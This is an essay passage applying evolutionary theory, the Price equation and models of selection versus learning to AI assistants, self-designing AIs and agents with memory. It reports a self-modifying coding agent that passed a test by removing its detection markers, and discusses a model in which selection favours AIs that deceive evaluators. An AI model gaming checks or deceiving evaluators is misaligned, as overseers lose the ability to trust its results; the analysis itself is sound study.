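In the *Origin of Species*, Darwin reported that domestic ducks have lighter wing bones and heavier leg bones, relative to the rest of the skeleton, than wild ducks. He attributed this to domestic ducks flying less and walking more than their wild ancestors, and he thought animals could inherit such effects of use and disuse. He explained the many flightless beetles of Madeira mainly by the wind having blown the stronger fliers out to sea, but he thought disuse had probably also helped to shrink the wings of the rest. In terms of the Price equation, his explanation of the beetles combines a sorting term and a within-lineage term with the same sign.

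In *Why We Need a Generalized Darwinism*, the economists Hodgson and Knudsen (2006) say that Darwin gave the inheritance of acquired traits more attention as he got older. They defend generalized Darwinism, the view that variation, inheritance and selection explain change in culture, economies and technology as well as in living things. They argue that these principles apply to any population of differing entities, such as business firms, that compete for scarce resources and can pass on solutions to their problems, whether those solutions were learned or arose by accident.

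Hodgson and Knudsen also argue that Lamarckian inheritance requires selection. Animals acquire scars and failing eyesight as well as strong muscles, and if they passed on everything they acquired, human babies would be as wrinkled as their parents. Some mechanism has to pass on the useful changes and block the harmful ones, and they write that "the only plausible mechanism is natural selection itself".

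In AI, an engineer can also do this job. If she understands an acquired fault, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy, she may remove it at the first attempt, without choosing among versions. Hodgson and Knudsen would reply that her skill and intentions also have causes, and that selection is somewhere among them. But as with Campbell's point about trial and error, past selection doesn't make a later repair a case of selection.

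In a companion paper, *Dismantling Lamarckism* (2006), Hodgson and Knudsen imagine a planet on which each generation of giraffes has longer necks than the last. Visiting social scientists conclude that the giraffes inherit their parents' stretched necks. Biologists on Earth object that a calf with a neck as long as its mother's wouldn't fit in the womb. The calf would instead have to inherit a stronger tendency to grow a long neck, so stretching would have to alter the parent's hereditary instructions. It would have to change the few instructions that affect necks and no others. Hodgson and Knudsen compare this to the work of an expert software designer and think it is very unlikely to happen in nature.

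Gradient descent achieves something like Lamarckian inheritance, because it calculates a separate adjustment for each weight, and the next version can start from the adjusted weights. This makes such inheritance much easier to achieve in AI than in animals such as giraffes. It is still imprecise, since training meant to change one trait sometimes disturbs others.

Hodgson and Knudsen also distinguish inheritance from contagion. They say that for something to replicate, the original has to help cause the copy, the copy has to resemble it, and the information that makes them alike has to come from the original. Laughter spreading around a room fails the last condition, because the listeners could already laugh.

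These conditions affect what we should call "Lamarckian". A company that changes its own routines has adapted, but no other company has inherited anything. If a second company then copies the written routines, it inherits instructions rather than a trait that developed from them. Hodgson and Knudsen therefore think the word "Lamarckian" usually confuses discussions of social change. In *Agreeing on generalised Darwinism* (2011), they call it misleading rather than strictly wrong.

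### Does human history have the right structure?

Lewontin wanted a much stricter test. In *Does Culture Evolve?* (1999), he and the historian Joseph Fracchia argued that neither of the usual kinds of theory shows that human history is a case of Darwinian evolution. Many social scientists had proposed the theories of cultural stages that Lewontin had called transformational in 1983. Biologists and anthropologists had instead looked for cultural counterparts of mutation, inheritance and selection. Fracchia and Lewontin thought that these writers oversimplified how people acquire a culture, and that they made up reasons for one cultural element to outlast another as they needed them. A variational theory needs separate elements that people hand on and that can become more or less common. But a child grows up in a family, a school and a language all at once, and doesn't receive a culture piece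 by piece from identifiable parents. Fracchia and Lewontin doubted that the word "evolution" added anything to ordinary history.

The British sociologist W. G. Runciman replied in *Culture does evolve* (2005) that the transfer of information between people is not a metaphor. Genes carry information that affects what an organism is like, and so do imitation and learning, although the mechanisms differ. He argued that in both cases variants compete and some last longer. He also denied that Darwinian theories of culture tacitly assume a fixed series of stages, since neither species nor cultures follow laws of development that would let anyone predict their future. Fracchia and Lewontin answered that his essay had not changed their minds. Runciman then complained that they had ignored his best example, evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when their success depends on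 what others do.

Runciman is right that learning literally transfers information. But this isn't enough for selection, since the teacher in Sober's classroom also transfers a great deal of information without selection. Runciman's argument also requires competition between variants, which we would have to look for separately in each case.

Fracchia and Lewontin's objection about separate elements is weaker for AI than for culture. A set of weights is a file with clear boundaries, and anyone who can count its downloads and running copies can say how common it is. But the objection still applies to a model's training data. A model learns from text by millions of people, much as a child learns from a whole society, so we can't trace most of its habits to a few parents.

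### How "day-ta" overtook "dar-ta"

An intermediate view between these positions is that a population can be more or less Darwinian, which Godfrey-Smith expressed with his Darwinian spaces. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) adapts this view into nested categories. The broadest includes any population of items of different types whose frequencies can change. Such a population is evolutionary if the frequencies at one time largely explain the frequencies at the next. It undergoes selection only if its members also reproduce and meet Lewontin's three conditions. In the narrowest category, the members pass on their traits by replication, as genes do.

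Claidière and colleagues think much of culture evolves without selection, because people often reconstruct what they learn instead of copying it. If a lecturer misspells a word on the board, a student may write it correctly in her notes. An experienced cook adapts a new recipe to his taste from the start. Morin (2016) adds in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution* that culture spreads largely through argument and selective trust, whose function may not be to reproduce ideas faithfully.

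When people reconstruct things in similar ways, their versions converge. Claidière and colleagues call this convergence "attraction". A child learning the word "red" hears people apply it to many shades, but may settle on a purer red than any of them, because human colour vision makes that shade stand out. Most children have the same kind of colour vision, so they learn nearly the same meaning even if they heard different examples.

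They illustrate attraction with an imaginary community of English speakers that borrows the Latin word "data". At first nearly everyone says "dar-ta", but "day-ta" fits English sounds better, so people who hear "dar-ta" often say "day-ta". The table shows how many later utterances each utterance leads to on average.

| Each utterance of | Later "dar-ta" | Later "day-ta" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
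| "dar-ta" | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| "day-ta" | 0.1 | 5 | 5.1 |

Each utterance leads to five more with the same pronunciation, so neither pronunciation is better at reproducing itself. But if only one utterance in 1,000 is "day-ta" to begin with, the 999 utterances of "dar-ta" lead to 4,995 of "dar-ta" and 3,996 of "day-ta". With five more from the single "day-ta", that pronunciation makes up 44% of the next round. After 40 rounds its share settles at 86%.

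To apply the Price equation, we can treat each later utterance as a descendant of the one that led to it. "Dar-ta" then has nine descendants and "day-ta" has only 5.1, so sorting works against "day-ta" in every round. "Day-ta" spreads anyway because so many descendants of "dar-ta" are "day-ta". When the share of "day-ta" is 86%, sorting lowers it by about eight percentage points a round and conversion raises it by the same amount. Someone who saw only the rise of "day-ta" might well conclude that it was the fitter variant.

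Another of their examples has no sorting at all. Every item leaves one later item of its own type and a tenth of an item of the other type. If there are 90 of type C and 10 of type D, the next round has 91 of C and 19 of D, so C's share falls from 90% to 83%. The population moves towards an even split, although every item leaves exactly 1.1 descendants. (Their illustration is a political party that drives some voters to its opponent.)

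Selection is a special case in this scheme. If "dar-ta" led almost only to "dar-ta" and "day-ta" almost only to "day-ta", conversion would be as rare as mutation, and the pronunciation that produced more of its own kind would become more common. Claidière and colleagues therefore think we should ask how much of an attraction is due to selection, rather than treat the two as competing explanations. An example of attraction without selection in AI would be the two companies whose new chatbots came out equally polite because they had learned from much the same internet text.

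### Four companies, one feature

Suppose four companies' assistants each have a quarter of the market. Assistant E gives a source for 80% of its factual claims, while F, G and H give one for 20%. Reviewers praise E, and the other three companies retrain their assistants to match it. The average rises from 35% to 80%. Since no assistant gains or loses users, all 45 percentage points are within-lineage change.

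This is transformational change by Lewontin's test. Fracchia and Lewontin would tell us to study the companies themselves, including who decided to match E and why.

Hodgson and Knudsen could describe the same events as selection by counting practices instead of assistants. One company gave sources regularly at the start and four do at the end, so the practice has spread and its alternative has become less common. They say that any account of "why some are imitated more than others" counts as selection. The retraining inside each company is adaptation, but the practice has passed from one company to another.

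On Claidière and colleagues' view, we can't yet tell whether this is selection, because we don't know how the three companies matched E. If they trained their assistants on E's answers, the practice reproduced itself much as a gene does, and its spread could count as selection among practices. If E only gave them the idea, and they all arrived at the same design because they had similar customers and tools, the practice spread mostly by attraction.

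The lecturer's spelling mistake suggests how to find out. Suppose E has the odd habit of citing the newest source instead of the best one. If the other assistants pick up the habit, their makers probably copied E. If all three others cite the best source, their makers corrected the mistake, as the student did, and would probably have ended up with much the same feature if another company had introduced it first.

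The figures for sources are the same under all three views, but the causes given by each view affect other traits differently. Suppose E also has a sycophancy rate of 0.30, while each of the other assistants has a rate of 0.10.

| | Claims with a source | Average sycophancy rate | E's market share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 35% | 0.15 | 25% |
| If the others match E's sources | 80% | 0.15 | 25% |
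| If E takes all the users instead | 80% | 0.30 | 100% |

Users who move to E get all of its traits, so sycophancy doubles, but companies that copy one feature can leave out the rest. Someone who called both outcomes "selection" and expected E's other traits to spread would be wrong about the second row of the table. The difference is smaller if the companies train on E's answers, because their assistants may then learn to flatter too.

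The causes also respond differently to interference. Keeping E's method secret would stop companies that needed to copy it, but would only delay those that could work it out themselves. Long contracts that stopped users from switching would prevent E from taking the market, but wouldn't necessarily stop other companies from matching E.

They would stop it if the other companies had acted only because they were afraid of losing users. This is a weakness of the strict view, because competition can cause a change even when the sorting term is zero. But the threat of losing users works through what managers believe about their users. If managers wrongly think users want sources, they will add them, and a theory of which assistants win users would not predict this.

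### When does "selection" only rename the change?

Hodgson and Knudsen's broad definition of selection compares an earlier set of entities with a later one. Every later member must be similar enough to some earlier member, and the frequencies in the later set must depend on the members' properties in their environment. Suppose that assistant E already gave sources, and that F, G and H began to do so only because a new law required every assistant to. Each later assistant would resemble E, and sources would be common because of the law. The broad definition seems to count this as selection, although E played no part in the change. If E had never existed, the same law with the same effects would count as the creation of a new variant. Calling the change "selection" here adds no information about what happened beyond the fact that the law changed three assistants.

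Their stricter conditions for replication avoid this problem. E didn't help cause the change in the other assistants or provide information for it, so the practice didn't replicate. Training on E's answers would satisfy all the conditions. The inclusive view is more informative when its defenders rely on these conditions than when they treat every explanation of unequal success as selection. Hodgson and Knudsen themselves say that Darwinian principles are never sufficient and that we always need to study the particular mechanisms too.

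Saying that the four assistants "were attracted" to giving sources is no more informative than saying that the practice "was selected". *If we are all cultural Darwinians what’s the fuss about?* points out that attraction, as Claidière and colleagues now define it, covers every instance of cultural change. They largely accept this, saying that attraction describes what needs explaining and that the explanation has to come from factors such as human psychology or the local environment.

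To show that selection among practices contributed to the change, we would also need to know which practices the companies saw and ignored. Suppose E's maker introduces ten features in a year, five cheap to build and five expensive, and other companies copy four of the cheap ones but only one of the expensive ones. These features form a population whose members differ in how often companies copy them, and cost may be the reason. If it is, next year's cheap features should also spread more widely, even if users would prefer the expensive ones. The inclusive view would then yield a testable prediction, although each assistant that acquired the features would still have changed transformationally.

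## When both kinds of change occur, which one drives the result?

Suppose AI assistants become more cautious over several years, while their makers retrain them and users switch to the more cautious ones. The trend alone doesn't show whether retraining or switching mattered more. In *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, Mesoudi (2020) simulated a population whose members each had a trait value between 0 and 100, starting at about 10. In some runs, newcomers often copied the member with the highest value, which is selection. In others, they copied someone at random and then tended to push the value upwards, which is transformation. The population reached the top of the scale either way. Selection worked better in larger populations, presumably because they are more likely to contain an unusually high value to copy. This may limit selection among AI assistants, since only a handful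 have many users.

Mesoudi also describes an earlier model in which selection determined where a trait settled, even when transformation was strong. So the process that makes a population change quickly may not determine where it ends up. Two mathematical models of AI published in 2026 help separate these questions.

### Two lineages after a change

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare how quickly a population adjusts with and without learning. To illustrate their model, suppose software agents can either act at once or check with their user first. In each generation, circumstances make one choice correct for every agent. Agents that choose correctly each leave the same number of copies, and the others leave none. A lineage's behaviour is the fraction of its agents that act at once.

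If acting at once succeeds in 60% of generations, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when 60% of its agents act at once. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) explains why, using a case in which one action succeeds 80% of the time and the other succeeds the rest of the time. An agent that always takes the first action succeeds 80% of the time, while one that takes it with a probability of 80% succeeds only 68% of the time. But if every agent in a lineage always takes the first action, the whole lineage dies out the first time the other one succeeds. Dividing the agents between the two actions prevents this, because some agents succeed in every generation.

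Growth regret is the growth that a lineage loses by behaving differently from this optimum. If acting at once pays with probability p and a fraction f of the lineage does it, the regret per generation is

R = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

Regret is zero when f equals p. For small errors, it rises roughly with the square of the error.

Now suppose the best fraction moves permanently from 0.5 to 0.6. Most agents belong to a lineage that still acts at once half of the time, but a few belong to an adapted lineage that already does so 60% of the time. The regret of the old behaviour is

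Δ = 0.6 log(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.020.

This is also the adapted lineage's growth advantage, about 2% per generation. Lo and Zhao consider three ways in which the population could adjust:

- **Selection alone:** both lineages keep their behaviour, and the adapted one spreads.
- **Selection with inherited learning:** the old lineage also closes a fixed fraction of its remaining gap in each generation and passes on the improvement. This fraction is λ (lambda). If λ is 0.1, the lineage's behaviour moves from 0.5 to 0.51, then to 0.519, and so on.
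- **Selection with learning and search:** the old lineage also makes several variants of itself in each generation. An outside evaluator picks the best one, which then learns as before.

### Why learning weakens selection

Lo and Zhao prove that the population's regret eventually shrinks at a rate of 2Δ per generation with selection alone, and at a rate of −2 log(1 − λ) with learning. The table applies these formulas to the move from 0.5 to 0.6.

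| | Long-run rate | Generations for regret to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 0.040 | 17 |
| With learning that closes 1% of the gap | 0.020 | 34 |
| With learning that closes 2% of the gap | 0.040 | 17 |
| With learning that closes 10% of the gap | 0.211 | 3 |

Learning therefore outpaces selection alone if it closes just over 2% of the gap per generation, and is about five times as fast if it closes 10%.

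The learning rate doesn't depend on Δ, although selection continues while the old lineage learns. This is because learning removes the difference that selection acts on. As the old lineage approaches 0.6, the adapted lineage loses its advantage and its share stops growing.

The Price equation shows that learning is expected to contribute much more than sorting. Suppose each lineage has half of the population and λ is 0.1. In the next generation, learning raises the average behaviour by about 0.005. Sorting has a 60% chance of raising it by 0.0045, if acting at once works better, and a 40% chance of lowering it by 0.0056, if checking works better. The expected gain from sorting is therefore only 0.0005, a tenth of the gain from learning. Someone who measured only one generation might well find the two effects about equally large. Once learning has halved the gap, it contributes half as much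 per generation, but the expected contribution of sorting falls to about an eighth of what it was, if the shares are still roughly equal.

Biologists have found something similar in animals. According to *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals*, learning typically slows genetic evolution in stable environments with a single best solution, because it makes animals with different genes behave more alike. This helps explain how humans can live in very different habitats without major genetic adaptations. But learning usually speeds up genetic evolution when the environment changes too fast for selection to track, or when a population could get stuck on a mediocre solution.

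The table also shows that slow learning can be worse than none. When learning closes 1% of the gap per generation, the adapted lineage gradually loses its advantage and may never take over, but the old lineage also improves slowly. Lo and Zhao found this in simulations of a larger change, from 0.4 to 0.6, that started with one agent in 10,000 in the adapted lineage. Selection alone took about 145 generations to cut regret to 1% of its initial level. Adding learning raised that to 223 generations when λ was 0.01 but lowered it to 22 when λ was 0.1.

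Selection alone took so long mainly because the adapted lineage was rare. Even with a steady advantage, a lineage that starts at 0.01% of the population needs many generations before it noticeably affects the average. In the move from 0.5 to 0.6, making the adapted lineage ten times rarer adds about 114 generations. If no adapted lineage exists, selection can't adapt the population, because the model doesn't include mutation. Learning still works, because the old lineage itself can improve.

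### Search, and searching for the wrong thing

With search, each variant closes a random part of the remaining gap, up to a maximum that depends on how hard the problem is. In the simulations of the change from 0.4 to 0.6, the maximum was half of the gap and λ was 0.1. Making one variant per generation cut the time from 22 generations to 6.2, and making ten cut it to 3.9.

Most of this improvement comes from Lo and Zhao's assumption that every attempt moves in the right direction, not from choosing among variants. When there is only one variant, the whole gain comes from that assumption. An average attempt closes a quarter of the gap and the best of ten closes about 45%, so choosing helps, but less than the assumption does. If the attempts were blind, choosing would matter much more.

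The evaluator can also be wrong. Suppose the best behaviour is 0.6, but the evaluator rewards agents for being close to 0.55, and learning moves them towards 0.55 too. Lo and Zhao prove that the lineage approaches 0.55 just as fast as it would have approached the correct target. Making more variants speeds this up. The lineage's scores keep improving even though its behaviour settles at 0.55 instead of 0.6.

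A real example comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code. One agent got a perfect score on a test that checked for false claims of tool use by removing the markers the test used to detect them.

In the model, selection can eventually correct the evaluator's mistake because it depends on which agents leave copies. The adapted lineage stays at 0.6 and outgrows the one at 0.55. But its advantage is only about 0.005, a quarter of what it was over the original behaviour, so the final correction takes four times as long as it would have under selection alone. If the evaluator had pushed the old lineage down to 0.4, the adapted lineage's advantage would have been about 0.081, and it would have taken over much faster. Selection therefore corrects mistakes more slowly when they leave a lineage at a smaller disadvantage.

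This result fits the model Mesoudi describes, in which selection determines where a trait settles. But the result depends on the adapted lineage being unaffected by the faulty evaluator. If every AI company trained its models to do well on the same flawed test, no lineage would stay at 0.6, and selection couldn't restore the right behaviour.

In the model, "right" also means only whatever makes a lineage grow. If users reward flattery, selection would "correct" an honest chatbot by replacing it with a flattering one. Brennan and colleagues make a similar point about "socialization", their term for an agent learning from human rewards how to balance its task against rules of conduct. They warn that a badly designed environment can teach bad behaviour just as effectively. Later training that rewards only finished tasks can also undo what the agent learned, although this is harder if the agent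 has had longer experience and retains that experience.

### Does selection make the average fitter?

The British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published his "fundamental theorem of natural selection" in 1930. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, quotes Fisher's clearest statement of it, that the increase in average fitness due to natural selection equals the genetic variance in fitness. The theorem is closely related to the Price equation. If the trait we follow is fitness itself, the equation's sorting term is the covariance of fitness with itself, which is its variance. A variance can't be negative, so sorting by fitness never lowers average fitness.

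Suppose two kinds of AI each make up half of a population. One leaves one descendant per generation and the other leaves three, so average fitness is 2. If the descendants are exact copies, the fitter kind's share rises to three-quarters, and average fitness rises to 2.5. But suppose the AIs design their successors instead, and the fitter kind's successors leave only two descendants each. Selection still contributes +0.5, but the change within the fitter lineage contributes 0.75 × (−1) = −0.75. Average fitness falls to 1.75, although the fitter kind left more descendants.

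Fisher's theorem covers only the part of the change in average fitness that is due to selection, though people have often misread it as a prediction that average fitness will rise. As Frank points out, Fisher insisted in 1941 that he had never written about the evolution of average fitness. He expected a worsening environment, including the evolution of competing species and other enemies, to roughly cancel the gains from selection (*Host–parasite coevolution* quotes the passages). Gardner gives an example in which selfish individuals do better than their neighbours, so selfishness spreads. Everyone then has more selfish neighbours, and average fitness falls.

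### AIs that design their successors

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AIs that design their own successors. An AI's fitness is the amount of computing power people give its successors. Harris represents the possible programs as a tree in which each program leads to one or more new ones, each with some probability, and no program appears twice.

Fitness does not have to rise in this model. In the simplest case, each AI designs a single successor that is slightly worse than itself. People may want to fund something better, but the tree has no other branch to select, so fitness can fall to zero. This is the most extreme case of change within a lineage overriding selection.

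Even when there are alternatives, the fittest AI at the start may not win. Suppose one AI has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while a second AI and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. The first lineage is larger after one generation, by 3 to 2, but the second is larger after five, by 32 to 3. Harris calls a lineage's long-run growth factor its "lineage exponent", which here is 1 for the first AI and 2 for the second. It depends on the fitness of an AI's descendants, not just its own.

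Something similar happens in biology when mutation is common. A very fit type of organism can lose to a less fit type if most mutations ruin the first but hardly affect the second. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and experiments with viruses have confirmed it. For AI, this suggests that a company's best model may be a poor starting point for new models if small changes to it often make it worse.

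### Locked copies

Harris proves that fitness reaches its maximum if it has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only copies of itself.

Suppose η is 10%. An AI with a fitness of 2 produces one locked copy for every nine successors it designs, and those successors and all their descendants have a fitness of 1. After the first generation, locked copies make up 10% of the population. Their number then doubles every generation while the number of other AIs stays the same, so locked copies make up 64% of the population after five generations and 98% after ten. Without locking, average fitness would have fallen to 1 and stayed there.

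If some of the new designs had been better than the original, their locked copies would have displaced those of the original in turn. Locking therefore lets the population keep each improvement and abandon failures. Selection drives the result in this model because the locked lineages, within which no further change occurs, eventually make up almost the whole population.

If we assume only that each AI has some chance of designing a successor at least as fit as itself, the population's long-run growth can't fall below a certain level, but its average fitness may keep going up and down. This is because a successor can be just as fit as its parent but worse at designing AIs.

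Locking also gives less protection when fitness has no upper limit. Each new AI might be so much fitter than the last that its descendants far outnumber all the earlier locked copies, while most of its designed successors are useless. Average fitness could then become enormous even though a large part of the population was failing. And if a single bad AI could cause a catastrophe, high average fitness wouldn't guarantee safety, whether or not fitness had an upper limit.

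### When selection favours both capability and deception

Harris uses the locking result to ask what happens if people give more computing power to AIs that deceive them. Suppose an AI can get up to 10 units of computing power for real capability and up to 2 more for deceiving its evaluators. With locking, the population approaches the highest total it can reach, which here is 12 units. An AI gets 12 units only by being as capable and as deceptive as possible, so selection favours both capability and deception.

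This result depends on Harris's assumptions that the two rewards add together and that being deceptive makes an AI neither better nor worse at designing capable successors. If deception took up so much of an AI's resources that its reward for capability fell by 3 units, its total would be only 9, and the honest AI would win. Evaluators who caught deceptive AIs and cut their funding could have the same effect. The result also requires that some AI in the tree designs a deceptive successor.

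Harris suggests funding AIs according to objective tests rather than human judgement. He accepts that AIs might still exploit flaws in the tests, but deceiving people would no longer get them funded. The suggestion is sensible where good tests exist, but Lo and Zhao's result for a faulty evaluator also applies to objective tests, so a flawed test could still lead AIs quickly to the wrong behaviour.

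### What depends on the assumptions

Lo and Zhao's model assumes that learning always moves towards its target, while Harris's allows an AI's successors to be better or worse. This explains much of the difference in their results. Lo and Zhao's claim that learning is faster than selection, and search faster still, depends on their assumption about learning, which often fails in human culture. *Culture without copying or selection* points out that people may consistently change what they learn in the same direction without making it more useful. Harris's finding that fitness can fall is safer, because it needs only one possible case in which successors get worse.

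Neither model lets lineages exchange anything. If the old lineage in Lo and Zhao's model could copy the adapted one, it might reach 0.6 almost at once, and sorting among lineages would matter even less. Harris acknowledges that his tree rules out merging programs or reusing parts of old ones. If AIs could do this, other lineages might copy a lineage's best or most deceptive ideas before it died out, and its lineage exponent would then be a poor measure of its influence.

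Lo and Zhao's conclusion that selection fades also depends on the environment changing only once. If the best behaviour kept changing, a lineage that learned faster than its rivals would stay closer to it, and selection would continue to favour that lineage.

Finally, both models use discrete generations. In Lo and Zhao's model, one round of learning takes exactly as long as one round of selection, but companies don't retrain their AI systems at the same pace as users switch between them. Suppose users reconsider their choice every month, but companies retrain once a year. With a growth advantage of 0.020 per month, learning would have to close about 21% of the gap at each retraining, instead of 2%, to match selection alone. If companies retrained every week and customers had yearly contracts, closing 0.04% each time would be enough. The 10% that Lo and Zhao use in their main simulations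 is an illustration, not a measurement of any AI system. To apply their comparison to a real market, we would need to know how much each update improves the trait, how often updates happen, and how quickly users switch.

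## Do agents that learn and remember shift the balance?

Companies retrain their AI systems only occasionally, but many agents now also change between updates, while people use them. This adds within-lineage change and gives selection more variation to act on. Identical running copies count as a single variant, but they can become different if they keep separate notes. If an operator then gives every copy the notes of the most successful one, part of the resulting change is sorting. The effect of learning on the balance therefore depends on what happens to the notes.

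### Where an agent keeps what it has learned

A language model works from its context, the text available to it for the current task. By itself it keeps nothing after the task ends, so an agent that learns needs somewhere to store what it has learned. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, distinguishes between storing it in the model's weights and storing it in the "harness", the surrounding software that holds memories and skills.

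A memory is usually a piece of text that the agent writes and the software later puts back into its context. A skill is a written procedure, such as the steps for filing an expense claim, that an agent loads when needed, and several agents can load the same skill. Updating the weights during use means training the model on its own recent work, often by changing only an adapter.

| | Notes and memories | Weights updated in use | Shared skill library |
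|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The text that an agent reads before it acts | The model, or an adapter attached to it | Procedures that many agents read |
| How long it lasts | Until someone deletes or rewrites it | Until later training overwrites it | Until its maintainers change it |
| Can someone copy it? | Yes, if they can export the text | Yes, if they hold the weights | Yes |
| Does it survive a new model? | The text does, but its effect may not | Usually not | The text does, but it may need revision |

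An adapter adjusts one particular model's weights, so developers usually have to train another when they change the model.

### What is in use in late 2026

Written memory is now a standard feature. ChatGPT got it in April 2024, mainly as a list of details that users had asked it to remember. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a second method, introduced a year later, in which a background process compiles a memory from a user's past chats. In June 2026 OpenAI began releasing a more capable version that also revises entries as time passes, so that a planned trip is later recorded as a past one.

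Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, takes notes by default on a programmer's corrections, preferences and current projects. According to Anthropic, the notes stay on the programmer's computer until the programmer or Claude deletes them. Teams share instruction files through the system that tracks changes to their code. One command imports instructions and skills from a rival coding agent.

Anthropic offers memory stores, still in beta, for companies that run many agents. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a store as a collection of text files that agents can read and edit. Stores work with all Claude models, and an operator can attach one store to many sessions. When a session ends, an agent without a store loses whatever it has built up.

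Updating a language model's weights during use is still mostly at the research stage. Anthropic doesn't change the weights behind a model's name, so a Claude agent that gets better at a job without a change of model does so because its notes have improved. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) describes updates that use very few training steps and little computing power as underexplored, although deployed systems would need roughly that kind of update. *CLaaS* (2026) presents a research system for training a deployed agent on its accumulated experience.

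Factories are a better place to look for models that learn in use. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reports that MVTec has developed a feature that adapts its machine-vision software to changing production. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested continual learning on five years of maintenance data from Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. Factories like Bosch's often produce too much sensor data to store it all and retrain models from scratch. Methods designed to learn new configurations without losing the old ones cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the alternatives.

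### Gains from memory, and forgetting

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared memory with weight updates directly. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, 109 tasks in four settings, such as fixing bugs in one code repository or repairing queries to one database. The agent learned only from its own attempts and the feedback on them. The researchers scored its first attempts at each task before it could learn from them, so a higher score meant earlier tasks had helped.

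| Version of the agent | Average success |
|---|---|
| No memory, fixed weights | 28.8% |
| Weights updated by self-distillation | 27.1% |
| Weights updated by reinforcement learning | 37.0% |
| Memory of successful attempts, fixed weights | 49.4% |
| Memory and reinforcement learning | 51.6% |

In self-distillation, the model learned to imitate a copy of itself that had seen a successful attempt or the feedback on a failed one. This lowered its success rate on tasks involving everyday apps from 57.7% to 44.8%. The advantage of memory also varied, and on the database tasks reinforcement learning alone did slightly better than the best form of memory.

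Memory changed the agent's habits as well as its scores. In the app tasks, it soon stopped looking up documentation it had already seen, which saved time. But in the database tasks, it increasingly submitted answers without running a query to check them. Adding reinforcement learning restored much of the checking. An operator who copied this agent's memory because of its high success rate might also spread the habit of submitting unchecked answers.

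An acquired trait also has to last until somebody copies it, and weight updates can erase what a model learned earlier. Erden and Faltings explain that a network training on a new task optimises only for that task, with no pressure to stay good at previous ones. *CLaaS* cites evidence that this forgetting gets worse as language models get larger, though confining updates to an adapter can reduce it. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning has a notable advantage over older methods here.

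Written skills don't change the model's weights, but they can still interfere with one another. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), agents revise their skills after feedback while the model stays fixed. A skill that every task can use may affect types of task the agent hasn't met yet, so testing a revision on past tasks isn't enough. The study therefore measured changes in performance on other types of task as well as the gain on the current one.

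### How copies grow apart

*Learning on the Job* (2026) concludes that agents with fixed weights can learn from the feedback they produce during normal deployment. Two copies that serve different customers will get different feedback.

Mirtaheri and colleagues' results show how much the order of tasks can affect the success of an agent with memory. They ran each version of the agent through the same tasks in five different orders. On the simulated laboratory tasks, the agent without memory had an average success rate of 15.6%, with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. With a memory that kept successful attempts and dropped the oldest when full, the agent averaged 46.1%, with a standard error of 5.9 points. The model and tasks were the same, so the much larger spread came from what the agent remembered. Five orders are too few to measure the spread precisely, and the best memory policy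 had a standard error of only 1.8 points.

Memory affects social behaviour too. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) let fifty agents post and send messages to one another without any assigned goal. All ran on the same model, but each had a fixed character description and a memory it wrote itself. When the researchers gave one agent another's memory, the recipient's behaviour moved about 60% of the way towards the donor's. Swapping the character descriptions had a slightly smaller effect.

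Some outcomes can be predictable even when agents have separate histories. Alisch and colleagues ran the same world ten times from identical starting conditions. The agents accumulated different experiences each time, yet 32 of 37 measures of the whole society were stable across the runs. Some pairs of agents also became regular contacts in several runs, more often than chance would explain. So copies may diverge in many details while a trait that matters to a forecast stays much the same.

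In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) observed six agents with internet access for about twelve weeks. Each agent rewrote the files that described its character and policies, and the software loaded those files when the agent next woke. One agent, which named itself sami, left a message beginning "To the next self who wakes up: good morning." The agents became recognisably different, but the researchers kept adding tools and processes during the run, so experience may not account for all the differences. OpenLife also has a way to sort agents, because each has a monthly budget and counts as dead if it runs out. Habits of saving money could therefore help some agents outlast others.

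Weights can diverge in the same way if each agent has its own. *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (2026) describes a design for simulating people in which each agent stores its accumulated experience in a separate adapter, so that the simulated people are less alike.

### Four copies of one agent

Suppose a chain of shops runs four copies of a customer-service agent, one per branch. At first, each copy approves half of all refund requests without asking a manager. After a month, the copies' experiences have changed how often they approve refunds on their own. The fourth copy gets the best ratings from customers, so the chain overwrites the other three copies' memories with the fourth's.

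| | Approval rates | Average | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | |
| After a month of use | 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.75 | 0.60 | Within-lineage change, +0.10 |
| After the overwriting | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75 | Sorting, +0.15 |

The second step is sorting because the fourth memory has gone from a quarter of the agents to all of them, while the other three have left no descendants. Sorting accounts for 0.15 of the total rise of 0.25, or 60%, and learning directly accounts for the other 0.10. The copies were identical at the start, so the sorting depended on differences that learning produced.

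This calculation follows the memories, which are the better choice here because they carry the habit. If we followed the four agents instead, each would have changed twice, and sorting would be zero. As with a company's trial versions, the sorting shows up only if the chain includes a measurement of the agents just before anything is overwritten.

This may not be selection for easy refunds, since customers may have liked the fourth copy for its short answers. Its branch may also have had easier customers, in which case its notes might not help the other branches.

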